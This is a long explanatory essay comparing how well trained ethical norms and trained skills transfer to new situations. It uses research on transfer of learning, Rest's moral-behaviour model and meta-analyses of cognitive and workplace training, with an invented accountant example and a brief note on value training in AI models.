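# Does trained ethical behaviour transfer to new situations as well as skills do?

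## What transfer means, and how to compare a norm with a skill

Transfer of learning is the use of something learned in one situation in a different situation. Suppose an accountant at a supermarket chain learns to write the quarterly financial report and to refuse if anyone asks for a false one. The accountant then takes a job at a hospital, where the money comes from research grants, the forms are new and nobody from the old firm is around. The skill of writing reports will probably carry over after a few difficult weeks. The refusal may not carry over even if the skill does, and nobody may find out until a department head asks the accountant to charge some staff hours to a grant that happens to have money left.

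Psychologists have studied transfer since about 1900, mostly with school subjects, puzzles and job skills. The hospital example raises the narrower question of whether lessons about conduct carry over less well than lessons about how to do things. Developers of AI models face this question too, because they train models in both and then release them into situations the training did not include.

### Skills and norms

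A skill is a learned ability to perform a task well when one tries. A norm is a learned standard for what to do or refuse to do, including when breaking it would be advantageous.

The words "when one tries to" mark the main difference between a skill and a norm. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, observed that in an art "he who errs willingly is preferable", while in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true. An accountant who writes a muddled report on purpose, to show a trainee what one looks like, can still be a good accountant, but one who signs a false report on purpose is worse than one who signs it by mistake. A fair test of a skill therefore gives people every reason to try, while a fair test of a norm has to leave them free to break it, and preferably gives them some reason to. So it matters whether a study recorded what people can do when they know they are being assessed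 (maximum performance) or what they usually do when they don't know (typical performance).

Norms and skills are not fully separate, because following a norm can itself take skill. Aristotle also observed that knowing light meats are wholesome does not help a man who cannot tell which meats are light. Similarly, the hospital accountant may firmly believe that false reports are wrong and still not realize that moving the staff hours makes the report false. A count of violations would treat that honest mistake the same as fraud. Some of any measured gap between norms and skills could therefore come from people lacking the skill to recognize when a norm applies. A study that records what people did but not what they noticed cannot distinguish this from a failure of the norm itself.

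### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to situations that closely resemble the training, and far transfer is transfer to situations that differ from it in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting or medium. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, illustrate near transfer with a garage mechanic who repairs a new model of car with much the same engine as the old one, and far transfer with a chess player who applies "take control of the center" to politics or investment. They warn that the two terms are intuitive and not based on a strict measure of closeness.

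Transfer has no sharp lower limit either. People always show what they have learned at a later time, and often in another room, so all learning involves a little transfer. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of whether practice tests produce learning that transfers. It left out studies in which only the time or place had changed, and counted those as ordinary learning. That is sensible for remembering a textbook, but for a norm it would exclude some of the most interesting cases, such as whether the accountant still refuses two years after the course, in a building where nobody else took it.

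### Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions

The best-known attempt to break "far" into parts is *When and where do we apply what we learn?* by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci (2002). They argued that a century of dispute over whether far transfer occurs had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". For example, one study might test transfer between two similar school topics on the same afternoon, while another might test transfer from school to working life ten years later. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy places every study on nine dimensions.

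Three of the nine dimensions describe the content, or what the learner transfers. "Learned skill" runs from a specific procedure to a general principle. The label fits a norm awkwardly, but a norm can also be specific or general. "Performance change" is the improvement a researcher looks for: speed, accuracy or a different approach to the task. "Memory demands" concern how much the learner has to supply unprompted. The learner may only have to carry out a procedure on request, may also have to recognize that it applies, or may have to recall it from among other possibilities. The other six dimensions describe the context. The table places the accountant's two lessons on all nine of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, with invented entries.

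| Dimension | The skill: writing the report | The norm: refusing to falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill (content) | Mostly a procedure, with a few principles about which costs belong to which period | A principle about not misleading readers, though a course may teach it as a procedure: whom to call, which form to file |
| Performance change (content) | Fewer errors, faster work | A different approach: the accountant declines. Speed hardly matters |
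| Memory demands (content) | Low. The deadline and the blank form prompt the work | High. Nobody labels the request as fraud |
| Knowledge domain | From retail sales to research grants | From sales booked too early to hours charged to the wrong grant |
| Physical context | From head office to a hospital | The same move |
| Temporal context | Two years since training, with practice every quarter | Two years since training, perhaps with no practice at all |
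| Functional context | From an exercise to a real report | From an exercise with nothing at stake to a request with a budget riding on it |
| Social context | Alone at a desk both times | Alone with a quiz, then face to face with a department head |
| Modality | From one spreadsheet to another | From multiple-choice questions to a conversation |

The same change of job requires the norm to transfer further than the skill, but this is not inevitable. A course in which trainees practised refusing aloud, with an actor playing an impatient boss, would reduce the distance for the norm on at least three rows of the table.

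Distance on each row is a matter of degree, and a single episode can be nearer on some rows than on others. The review *Transfer*, written for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns some genetics in class and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The subject is nearly the same and only weeks have passed, so the transfer is near in domain and time. The place is quite different, and so is the medium, which has changed from exam questions to conversation.

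The memory row is the easiest to overlook. The same review divides transfer into three steps: the learner recognizes that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalls it, and applies it. A student who heard about "heat" and "potential" in chemistry may not recognize the same concept in a biology course that uses "energy" and "work". Similarly, the department head at the hospital is unlikely to use the word "falsify" and will probably talk about reallocating hours. The National Academies' *Transfer*, a chapter on training and job performance, describes a proposal by Charney and Reder that learners never practice recognizing when to use a procedure if the training always makes it obvious which one to use. An ethics course has this problem whenever it labels the next case as fraud before students read it.

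*Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes Barnett and Ceci as saying that transfer is most likely when a deep general principle is applied to a specific task, when the two tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task requires little memory. The accountant's norm is a general principle, but applying it in a new situation depends heavily on memory.

### Effect size, and why one number is not enough

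Most of the research on training reports its results as an effect size, written d. It is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

d = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) / standard deviation

If trained accountants score 68 on a test, untrained ones score 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare tests with different scales. The psychologist Jacob Cohen offered a rule of thumb that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. *Social and Emotional Learning Associated With Universal Curriculum-Based Interventions* applies this rule to programs for young children.

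Studies without an untrained group compare people before and after training, and their d can mislead. *Personality Change Through Arts Education*, a review that had to calculate most of its effect sizes itself, used a different formula for each design. Its before-and-after formula divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. If every accountant improves by roughly the same amount, that standard deviation is small and d is large. If the average rises from 60 to 68, as before, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 4, d is 2.0 for the same eight points. Anyone comparing a before-and-after study of ethics training with a two-group study of skill training first needs to check how each d was calculated.

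Barnett and Ceci went further and called it misguided to estimate any single effect size for far transfer, because their taxonomy allows so many kinds of context. Even if each of the six context dimensions had only two settings, near and far, there would be 64 combinations, before counting differences in content. Researchers have tested some of these combinations often and others never, so an average over the existing studies depends on which combinations they chose and how often they tested each.

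Pan and Rickard's results show that transfer can vary widely around its average, even within one narrow technique. Across 192 effect sizes from 122 experiments, practice testing improved performance on transfer tests by an average d of 0.40, compared with seeing the material again. The benefit was greatest when only the test format changed, when students had to apply ideas or draw inferences, and in medical diagnosis. It was among the weakest for material that students had studied but not practiced. After Pan and Rickard corrected for journals' tendency to favor positive results, the estimates often showed no transfer without the helpful conditions.

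Dinsmore, Baggetta and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Initial Learning, Problem Features, Prior Knowledge, and Pattern Recognition*, object that taxonomies of transfer typically consider one dimension at a time, although learning varies on several at once. The objection applies to much of the research that simply sorts studies into near and far transfer, but less to Barnett and Ceci, who classified each study on several dimensions together. Either way, we can't say whether norms transfer worse than skills without specifying what each is transferring from and to.

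### The transfer ratio

Suppose, then, that the conditions are settled. A simple way to compare a norm with a skill is to ask what share of the original improvement survives the move:

T = (gain in the new situation) / (gain in the trained situation)

A T of 1 means that the whole improvement carried over, and a T of 0 means that none did. Suppose training raises the accuracy of a group of accountants from 40% to 90% on the kind of report they practiced, and from 40% to 80% on an unfamiliar kind. The gains are 50 points and 40 points, so T = 40 / 50 = 0.8. The same group also takes a course on refusing to falsify reports. Violations fall from 50% to 5% in situations like those in the course, and from 50% to 30% in the new job. The gains are 45 points and 20 points, so T = 20 / 45 ≈ 0.44. In this example, the share of the improvement that carried over is a little over half as large for the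 norm as for the skill.

Vision researchers already use this ratio and call it the "transfer index". In *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity*, ten people practiced telling apart slightly different tilts of a striped pattern over five daily sessions. The smallest difference they could detect shrank by 42% at the practiced orientation and by 12% when the pattern was rotated by 90 degrees. The index was 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.49, or from almost no transfer to about half. Wide intervals are a typical problem with this ratio, because a ratio of two uncertain numbers is more uncertain than either of them, and a sample of ten people makes this worse. A second vision study, *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer*, calculates two indices for one course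 of training, one for a new orientation and one for a new curvature. The same training can therefore have many values of T, one for each pair of trained and new situations.

Older research on flight simulators and other training devices instead measured how much training time they saved. *Measurement of Effectiveness for Training Simulations* (Korteling, Oprins and Kallen, 2013) describes the standard formulas. If trainees need 20 hours on the real equipment to reach a set standard, but only 16 after 8 hours in a simulator, the "percentage of transfer" is 4 / 20, or 20%, and the "transfer effectiveness ratio" is 4 / 8, or 0.5. These figures are useful to whoever pays for the simulator, but they suit norms badly. To calculate them for honesty, an employer would have to let new accountants commit fraud on the job and count the hours they took to reach the required standard.

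Dividing by the gain in the trained situation also guards against mistaking a failure to learn for a failure to transfer. Dinsmore and colleagues complain that transfer experiments often make this mistake by treating exposure to a lesson as learning. In their own study of 178 people, nearly 11% could not solve the original problem even after reading and summarizing it, so the researchers planned to exclude them from the transfer analysis. Similarly, if an ethics course changes nothing in either the classroom or the new job, the result is evidence about the course, not about transfer. T is undefined when the classroom gain is zero and very unstable when the gain is tiny.

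Counting only violations also has a weakness, because an accountant who refuses to adjust any report will never falsify one but will be useless. Dinsmore and colleagues argue that successful transfer includes knowing when a lesson does not apply, and that applying it in the wrong place is negative transfer. A test of the norm should therefore include some requests that look suspicious but are legitimate, and count refusals of those as failures.

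### Where the comparison can go wrong

In the invented example, both measures started from the same level in the old and the new situation, which rarely happens in practice. Suppose instead that only 8% of untrained accountants would falsify a report at the hospital, and that the course cuts this to 4%. The gain is 4 points, against 45 in training, so T falls to 0.09, which looks like a near-total failure. Measured as proportions, however, the course removed 90% of violations in training and 50% at the hospital, a ratio of 0.56. Both calculations are correct. They agree when the starting points are equal, but when the starting points differ, the choice of method can decide the answer. This problem is likely to matter more for norms than for skills, because most people do not commit fraud on most days, which often leaves little room for training to improve their behaviour.

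*Feature reliability determines specificity and transfer of perceptual learning in orientation search* had a version of this problem. Two groups practiced a visual search task with lines at different tilts and then swapped tilts, but one set of tilts was harder from the start. The researchers compared each group's score after the swap with the scores the other group got on those tilts on its first and last days of training. With this correction, they found some transfer in both directions. The equivalent for the accountants is to measure their gain at the hospital relative to how untrained people behave there.

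The comparison can also be distorted if the norm is tested further from its training situation than the skill is. A study might test report-writing on a slightly altered form the next morning, and honesty two years later under a new boss. A lower T for honesty would then reflect the greater distance. Testing both in the same new job at the same time may not fix this, because, as the table above shows, one job can be near for the skill and far for the norm.

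Researchers also tend to judge distance after they know the result. The biology teachers' review compares two experiments. In one, students applied knowledge about bat wings to aircraft design. In the other, students failed to transfer between two ideas from the same section of a textbook chapter. The review explains the difference by calling the first transfer relatively near and the second much farther, though an outsider would probably have guessed the opposite. The National Academies chapter identifies the same circularity in the older theory that transfer depends on "identical elements" shared by two tasks, since working out the shared elements only after observing transfer explains nothing. A comparison between norms and skills is convincing only if researchers set the distances before they know the results.

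A norm can transfer as well as a skill by every statistical measure and still not transfer well enough to rely on, because the acceptable rate of failure may be lower. Accuracy of 80% on an unfamiliar kind of report may be acceptable, since a colleague will check the figures and the accountant will improve. A 5% rate of fraud may not be, and that was the rate in the situations the course covered. If the norm had transferred as well as the skill, with a T of 0.8, violations in the new job would have fallen only from 50% of requests to 14%. Even an accountant who gives in to 5% of improper requests has a 64% chance of producing at least one false report in twenty requests, if the requests are independent.

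### The same ideas for AI models

Developers make a language model by training it on a very large body of text, and most then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some fine-tuning adds abilities, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. Value training is meant to give a model norms rather than abilities; a developer might use examples in which an assistant declines to invent sales figures. A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike the examples in the model's training. The term is roughly equivalent to "far" transfer in people, and just as vague about how far. The transfer ratio applies to models unchanged, and one part of it is easier to measure than with accountants, because developers can keep a copy of the model from before value training and test both versions on the same unfamiliar task.

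## Psychological reasons why norms might transfer worse, or better

A norm can have a low transfer ratio because people don't notice that it applies, or because they notice and ignore it. Psychologists have two models that help to distinguish these failures, one for learning in general and one for moral behaviour.

### Detect, elect, connect

Perkins and Salomon later proposed the general model. *Transfer, Transition, or Transformation?* (Middleton and Baartman, 2013) describes it as three "bridges" between a lesson and its use. Detecting is noticing that an earlier lesson may apply to the present situation, electing is deciding to pursue that link, and connecting is working out how the lesson fits.

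Suppose the accountant is two months into the new job. The hospital is buying a payroll system, and the accountant joins the four-person panel that scores the bids. The accountant's sister is a salesperson for one of the bidders. The supermarket's ethics course taught that staff should declare any personal interest in a purchase and leave the decision to others, but all its examples were about food wholesalers who gave concert tickets to buyers.

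The accountant may not think of the course, because nobody has offered any tickets and the sister's name appears nowhere in the bid. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the memory demands are high. If the accountant does detect the link, electing to act on it means telling near-strangers about a relative, leaving the panel one member short and perhaps costing the sister her commission. Connecting still takes some thought, because the accountant has to find out whom to tell and whether to skip one bid or leave the panel.

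The accountant's skill at comparing costs has to cross the same bridges, but the first two are easy. The scoring sheet has a column for costs, so the accountant will detect the need to compare them, and electing to do so is just part of the job. Connecting is the hardest, because nurses' night shifts do not work like supermarket shifts. According to Middleton and Baartman, Perkins and Salomon think that motivation affects detecting and matters even more for electing, where old habits often get in the way. The accountant's norm is most likely to fail at electing, which is the easiest bridge for the skill.

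### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest developed a four-component model of moral behaviour in the 1980s. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, lists the components as moral sensitivity, judgment, motivation and character. Sensitivity is being aware of how one's actions affect other people and of what else one could do. Judgment is working out which option is right. Motivation is putting that option ahead of other things one wants, and character is carrying it through.

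On the hospital panel, sensitivity means seeing that the rival bidders and the hospital have something to lose, and that the accountant could step aside. Judgment means concluding that the accountant should do so. Motivation means putting that conclusion ahead of the sister's commission and a quiet start in a new job. When the accountant raises the matter, the chair replies that everyone in town is related to somebody and asks to move on. The accountant then needs character, in Rest's sense, to raise it again.

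The two models partly overlap. Perkins and Salomon's detecting is part of Rest's sensitivity, connecting is mostly judgment, and electing resembles motivation. Their model has no real counterpart to carrying the decision through against resistance. Rest's components also don't follow a fixed order. Jordan quotes Rest and colleagues on the "complex feed-forward and feed-backward loops" between them. For instance, an accountant who dreads telling the panel may start to find reasons why having a sister in sales is not really a conflict of interest.

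Someone can be good at one component and poor at another. Jordan describes a test in which dental students observed a professional interaction and had to identify its ethical issues unprompted. Among first-year students, scores correlated at 0.51 with scores on a standard test of moral judgment. Among third-year students, the correlation was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Judgment also predicts behaviour only weakly. Jordan cites estimates that it explains about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. Yet most studies of professional education measure only judgment, as Bebeau points out in *The defining issues test and the four component model*.

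Motivation and character seem to depend heavily on the workplace. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of ethics in the treatment of swallowing disorders, found much literature on recognizing and reasoning through dilemmas, but little on acting under time pressure, hierarchy or fear of lawsuits. The review concludes that therapists are well equipped to recognize dilemmas and reason through them, though a gap in the literature is only indirect evidence about the therapists. *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale* found a correlation of 0.73 between ethical motivation and ethical action in nursing students, and suggests that standardized protocols in Chinese hospitals make it easy to act on that motivation. These are questionnaire scores, so they may reflect how students see themselves more than what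 they do on a ward. If the protocols do explain the correlation, a nurse who moved somewhere with looser procedures could keep the motivation but act on it less often.

Counting the steps at which ethical action can fail doesn't show that norms transfer worse than skills, because the number of steps depends on how the theorist divides the process. Sternberg's *Cognitive Model of Ethical Reasoning* lists eight steps before an ethical action. If the accountant had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest, the chance of passing all eight would be 0.9⁸, or 43%. With three steps it would be 73%. Payroll accounting could also be divided into eight steps, and the same calculation would then apply to it.

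It matters more whether any of the steps are unique to norms. Narvaez (2017) treats Rest's components as sets of skills that people can learn as they progress from novice to expert. That seems reasonable for noticing, judging and even standing up to a brusque chair, which a trainee can rehearse. If so, those parts of a norm should transfer about as well as other skills do. Giving the norm priority is harder to treat as a skill, because when we test a skill we normally assume that people want to do well.

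### What people can do and what they will do

Researchers who study job performance attribute the difference between maximum and typical performance mainly to motivation. During a short test that people know about, nearly everyone tries hard, so scores depend mostly on ability. On an ordinary working day effort varies, so motivation matters more. A meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.42 between maximum and typical performance, so either one accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other.

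A 2015 meta-analysis of 144 papers applied the same distinction to training. Maximum transfer is how much of the training people could use on the job, and typical transfer is how much they do use. The researchers pooled the correlations between each kind of transfer and seven predictors, then ran regressions on them to see which predictors mattered for each kind. Four predictors were results of the training: factual knowledge, acquired skill, confidence, and motivation to use the training. The other three were cognitive ability, conscientiousness and support at work.

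Knowledge, acquired skill and cognitive ability were the stronger predictors of maximum transfer, while confidence, motivation, conscientiousness and workplace support were the stronger predictors of typical transfer. Knowing the material only weakly predicted using it day to day. When the researchers excluded two outlying studies, the correlation between knowledge and typical transfer was 0.11, equivalent to about 1% of the variation. They kept both studies in their main analysis because the overall pattern was the same either way.

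Maximum and typical transfer were only weakly correlated. This result is the most striking but also the least secure, because few studies had measured both, and those had small samples. The researchers warned that sampling error could explain the low figure. Given the 0.42 found for job performance, the true correlation may well be higher, though still far from 1.

This research is about training in general, so applying it to norms requires an inference. A norm has to hold in typical conditions, since the rule about declaring interests is meant for times when nobody is checking, whereas most tests of skill measure maximum performance. If the 2015 findings extend to norms, then whether the accountant declares the sister depends mainly on motivation and workplace support, while test results for skills depend mainly on ability. An accountant who moves from the supermarket to the hospital keeps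 the ability but loses the supportive boss, which is a reason to expect norms to transfer worse. This reason isn't decisive, because conscientiousness also predicts typical transfer, and the accountant keeps that too.

Skills may also decline in ordinary use. An accountant who reconciles a grant account perfectly in a test may skip half the checks on a Friday afternoon. Comparing a test of skill with a covert check on honesty may therefore measure the difference between tests and ordinary life. A written ethics exam can mislead in the opposite direction, because it measures maximum performance. An accountant who passes it in a new setting has shown only an ability to find the right answer there.

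### Why norms might transfer worse

Perhaps the best argument that norms transfer worse is that, in the months after the move, the accountant will get feedback that corrects mistakes in the skill but rewards lapses in the norm. If the accountant gets the hospital's payroll costs wrong, the totals will not match, or a nurse will phone about a missing night allowance. Perkins and Salomon observe that people who carry the wrong habits into a new field usually soon correct themselves with experience. But a lapse involving the sister brings no such correction. The panel finishes on time, the sister is grateful, and the losing bidders never find out why they lost. So the norm should weaken over time even if it transfers well at first, while the skill should recover from early mistakes.

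Jordan recounts a case that fits this pattern. In the 1970s a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed reports about the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. He saw photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's safety had woken him at night when he began the job, but had faded during his time there. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't show how much of the change came from the company's rewards and how much from habituation to bad news.

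The argument depends on how much feedback people get, which varies among both norms and skills. Punctuality is a norm, and a new employee who keeps everyone waiting will soon hear about it. Nobody may ever check a forecast of staff costs for the next ten years, even though forecasting is a skill. If the argument is right, transfer should be poor for norms that people can break unnoticed and to their own advantage, and for skills whose results nobody sees.

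Temptation is a different problem, because it can grow even when the new situation looks just like the old one. If people keep a norm only as long as it matters more to them than what they stand to gain, the accountant could refuse a hundred pairs of concert tickets, which are fairly easy to turn down, and still give in when a sister's commission is at stake. In Sternberg's seventh step, someone who is about to act realizes that doing so could lead to the loss of a promotion, a job or even a life, and reconsiders. Temptation has no exact equivalent for skills, though boredom is close.

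But a strong temptation may also make the ethical issue more obvious. In a study by Butterfield and colleagues, described by Jordan, professionals who gather intelligence on rival companies read a workplace scenario and listed the issues they thought its main character would consider important. They mentioned ethical or legal issues more often when the consequences were larger (a standardized effect of 0.26), when they perceived more social agreement about the matter (0.28) and, contrary to the researchers' prediction, when competition was fiercer (0.17). All three effects are modest, and unlike the accountant, the participants had nothing to gain from overlooking the issue.

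People can also break a norm without realizing it. In another study that Jordan reviews, viewers of a television news story about a hit-and-run accident noticed about half of the story's general features, but on average only 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues in the way it was reported and fewer than two of the six groups of people affected. The lists may not have been equally difficult, so the comparison is rough. Experience in a field seems to help. Third-year dental students noticed more than first-years did, which Jordan takes as a sign that moral sensitivity depends on expertise. The accountant who knew the grocery trade well may therefore miss ethical issues at the hospital.

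Violations that nobody notices are missing from the data. An employer who counts only the conflicts of interest that are discovered will therefore overestimate how well the norm transferred. If norms transfer worse than skills, the measured gap could be smaller than the real one.

### Why norms might transfer better

A norm that consists mostly of a general principle requires very little knowledge, so it should transfer better than a skill that depends on local detail. "Declare your interest and let others decide" applies equally well in a supermarket, a hospital or a chess club, whereas payroll accounting depends on a mass of local detail. Perkins and Salomon cite research on experts in chess, physics and medical diagnosis whose performance relied on large stores of specialized knowledge, with general principles playing a fairly weak role.

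Perkins and Salomon also distinguish two routes by which transfer happens. On the "low road", familiar conditions trigger a well-practised response, as when a car driver rents a small truck and finds the steering wheel and gear shift work as expected. On the "high road", a person deliberately extracts a principle and looks for places where it fits. This takes time and effort, but it can work in situations much less like the original one. A simple, general norm seems well suited to the high road.

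People who have learned a principle still have to think of it when it applies. Perkins and Salomon describe experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a disguised version in which monsters pass crystal globes to one another. The rules are logically equivalent, but people who had worked on one version usually failed to recognize it in the other. Once someone pointed out the connection, they could use what they had learned. Similarly, people may fail to notice that a norm applies but follow it well once reminded. *Multiple Health Behavior Programs in School Settings* recommends building such reminders into teaching, with teachers stating a general rule, such as how to refuse an offer, and then prompting students to apply it to both tobacco and sex.

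People can also apply a simple rule too widely, like the accountant who refuses to adjust any report. Middleton and Baartman report work by Schwartz and colleagues on such "overzealous transfer", in which people use a familiar routine because a new situation looks similar.

Another reason for optimism is that people hold many norms long before any course. Most children hear about fairness at home, at school and in games, and get years of practice with it. Perkins and Salomon say such varied practice helps learning to transfer, and they contrast two studies of literacy. Luria found broad effects on thinking in Russia, where people used reading and writing for many purposes. Scribner and Cole found no such effects among the Vai, an African people who used their own script in a very specific way. Everyday fairness is more like the Russian case.

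If the accountant would have declared the sister even without a course, the norm has carried over perfectly and the training has added nothing. The transfer ratio counts only gains from training, so it would not include this transfer. People's norms may therefore transfer well even if ethics training does little for them.

People also bring competing norms to a new situation. As a child, the accountant learned to be fair, but also to be loyal to a sister and polite to people such as a new employer. The new workplace may also have its own standards. Middleton and Baartman mention student teachers who found that schools held different values about teaching from those they had met at university. A newcomer who gives up an old norm may be learning a new one rather than yielding to temptation.

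A norm could be especially durable if it became part of how someone sees themselves. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* cites research by Walker and colleagues on people who had behaved with exceptional morality, some of whom had fused their sense of self with particular moral goals. For an accountant like that, hiding the sister's job would be a loss in itself, whatever the hospital rewarded. Similarly, in research by Stevenson that Middleton and Baartman summarize, apprentice car mechanics who felt ownership of what they had learned were better at transferring it, and this mattered most for far transfer. But those apprentices were learning a trade, so ownership may help skills as much as norms, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

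Moral exemplars are also unrepresentative of accountants, because researchers select them for being unusual. And a person's identity can depend on the people around them. *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* notes that people draw moral motivation from the groups they identify with. When someone who was honest because "we don't do that here" changes jobs, they have to find out what their new colleagues do.

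### What would tell the two sides apart

Each side can explain almost any single result after the fact, so a useful test needs a prediction on which they disagree in advance. How transfer changes over time is a good candidate. If feedback matters most, the skill should improve in the new job while the norm declines. If generality and identity matter most, the norm should start high and stay there. The table gives invented transfer ratios for the two predictions.

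| | First month in the new job | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, on either view | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Norm, if feedback matters most | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Norm, if generality and identity matter most | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, whichever side was right, a study that stopped after a month would find that norms transfer better than skills, and a study that looked only at the second year would find the reverse. To tell which side was right, researchers would have to follow the same people over the whole period and measure both lessons in ordinary working conditions. They would also need a comparison group of newcomers who had not taken the course, because lax habits at a hospital would affect everybody.

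Changing the feedback would be a more direct test. Some hospitals could check a random sample of purchases for undeclared family ties and tell staff what they found. If norms weaken because feedback is missing, the decline should slow or stop in those hospitals, but if staff declare their interests because of who they think they are, the checks should make little difference. Researchers could also vary temptation by comparing panels in which the relative earns a commission with otherwise identical panels in which the relative has a fixed salary.

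A small addition to the experiment would distinguish accountants who miss a conflict of interest from those who notice it and stay silent. Half the panels would get the usual scoring sheet, and the other half would get one with an extra line at the top asking whether any member of the scorer's family works for a bidder. If declarations rise to nearly the true number of family ties, most of the accountants who stayed silent on the usual sheet had not made the connection. If many accountants with a family tie tick "no", they noticed the conflict and chose to hide it.

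## Meta-analyses of skill training: how far skills transfer

The claim that norms transfer worse than skills assumes that skills transfer well. Whether they do depends mostly on how similar the new task is to the training. Training for a particular job usually improves performance on that job, but by less than it improves scores on a test at the end of the course. Exercises meant to improve thinking in general mostly improve performance on similar exercises.

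### Brain training, chess and music

The most discouraging evidence about transfer comes from cognitive training, in which people practice a demanding mental task to try to improve their general abilities. Many programs train working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. A trainee might watch a series of squares light up and then repeat the series backwards.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of other meta-analyses. It combines ten of them, with 1,555 effect sizes from 21,968 participants. Four covered working-memory training, in typical children, children with learning disabilities, adults and older adults. Six covered chess, music, exercise games and three kinds of video-game training. Every study had a control group, a test before the training and an objective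 test after it.

For working-memory training, near transfer meant better scores on other memory tasks. For all the programs, far transfer meant better scores in areas such as reasoning, language, mental speed and schoolwork.

Sala and colleagues then corrected for placebo effects and publication bias. People who have spent weeks on "brain training" may expect to do better on the next test, and so try harder. To remove this placebo effect, the researchers kept only studies with an active control group, whose members also did something engaging and mentally demanding. Publication bias is a problem because results from small studies vary more by chance. If journals prefer impressive results, the small studies they publish will show larger effects than the big ones. In one of their corrections for this, the researchers fitted a line through the studies' effect sizes and standard errors, and used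 it to estimate the effect in a study with no sampling error.

| Average effect size | Working-memory training, near transfer | Working-memory training, far transfer | All programs, far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The correction reduces near transfer and eliminates far transfer. Even the uncorrected far-transfer effect of 0.12 standard deviations would equal less than two points on an IQ test, where one standard deviation is 15 points. Sampling error could explain all the variation between the programs' average far-transfer effects, so the programs did not differ reliably.

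Sala and colleagues did not pool people's gains on the exercises they had practiced, so none of these figures is a transfer ratio. The nearest equivalent is far transfer as a share of near transfer. For working-memory training, that share is 40% without corrections and about 5% with both corrections.

An earlier set of meta-analyses, all on children and young adolescents, shows how much the control group matters. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist*, found average far-transfer effects of 0.34 for chess, 0.16 for music and 0.12 for working-memory training. The effect for music was 0.25 compared with children who did nothing special, but only 0.03 compared with active control groups. For working-memory training, it was 0.18 and 0.05. Near transfer from working-memory training to other memory tasks hardly changed, at 0.46 and 0.44, so a placebo effect can't explain it.

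Chess appeared to transfer best in 2017 partly because its studies were the weakest. Only one had an active control group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Two years later, Sala and colleagues excluded 18 of the 24 studies in the original chess analysis, mostly because the pupils had chosen to take part, had not been tested beforehand, or were assessed by questionnaire. With three other studies added, the average effect fell to 0.13. Chess players do score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, but this could easily be because clever people take up chess.

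The exact figure of zero deserves some caution. When correcting for publication bias showed no clear sign of a real effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the estimate closest to zero, which pushes the average toward their conclusion. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this choice, because studies with active control groups average only 0.04 even without the correction. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet (2019), in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, also found near-zero far transfer in 50 studies of one commercial working-memory program.

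Sala and colleagues go further and call the lack of far transfer an invariant of human cognition. That is a strong conclusion to draw from programs that mostly last weeks or months, with participants tested as soon as training ends. They also acknowledge that education has a modest but fairly consistent effect on cognitive ability. Many years of varied practice may therefore produce far transfer even though six weeks of memory games cannot.

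These studies also test a more distant kind of transfer than the accountant needs in order to refuse to falsify a hospital report after a supermarket's ethics course. Getting better at mathematics by playing chess is more like becoming a more faithful friend because of that course, which few people would expect.

### Training for a job

Workplace training aims for much nearer transfer, since employers teach people things they are supposed to use at work. *Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) pooled 397 effect sizes from 162 sources published between 1960 and 2000. It excluded studies that only compared the same people before and after training, a design that can inflate d.

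They sorted the outcomes into four levels. Reactions are what trainees think of the course. Learning is what they can show on a test, and behaviour is how they perform on the job, usually measured by a supervisor's ratings or objective records. Results are benefits to the organization, such as higher productivity. The average effect on reactions was 0.60, from only 15 effect sizes. The table gives the average effects for the other three levels, with the number of effect sizes in brackets.

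| Type of skill | Learning | Job behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.63 (234) | 0.62 (122) | 0.62 (26) |
| Psychomotor, such as operating equipment | 0.80 (22) | 0.71 (24) | 0.43 (4) |
| Interpersonal, such as handling conflict | 0.68 (65) | 0.54 (56) | 0.88 (7) |
| Cognitive, such as solving problems | 0.58 (143) | 0.61 (37) | 0.60 (9) |

The average effects on job behaviour (0.62) and learning (0.63) are an unreliable basis for measuring transfer because they come largely from different studies, with different courses and trainees. Their ratio, 0.98, would imply that almost nothing was lost between the classroom and the job. For cognitive skills taught only by lecture, the average effect was 0.45 on learning and 0.71 on job behaviour, which would imply that trainees used more than they had learned.

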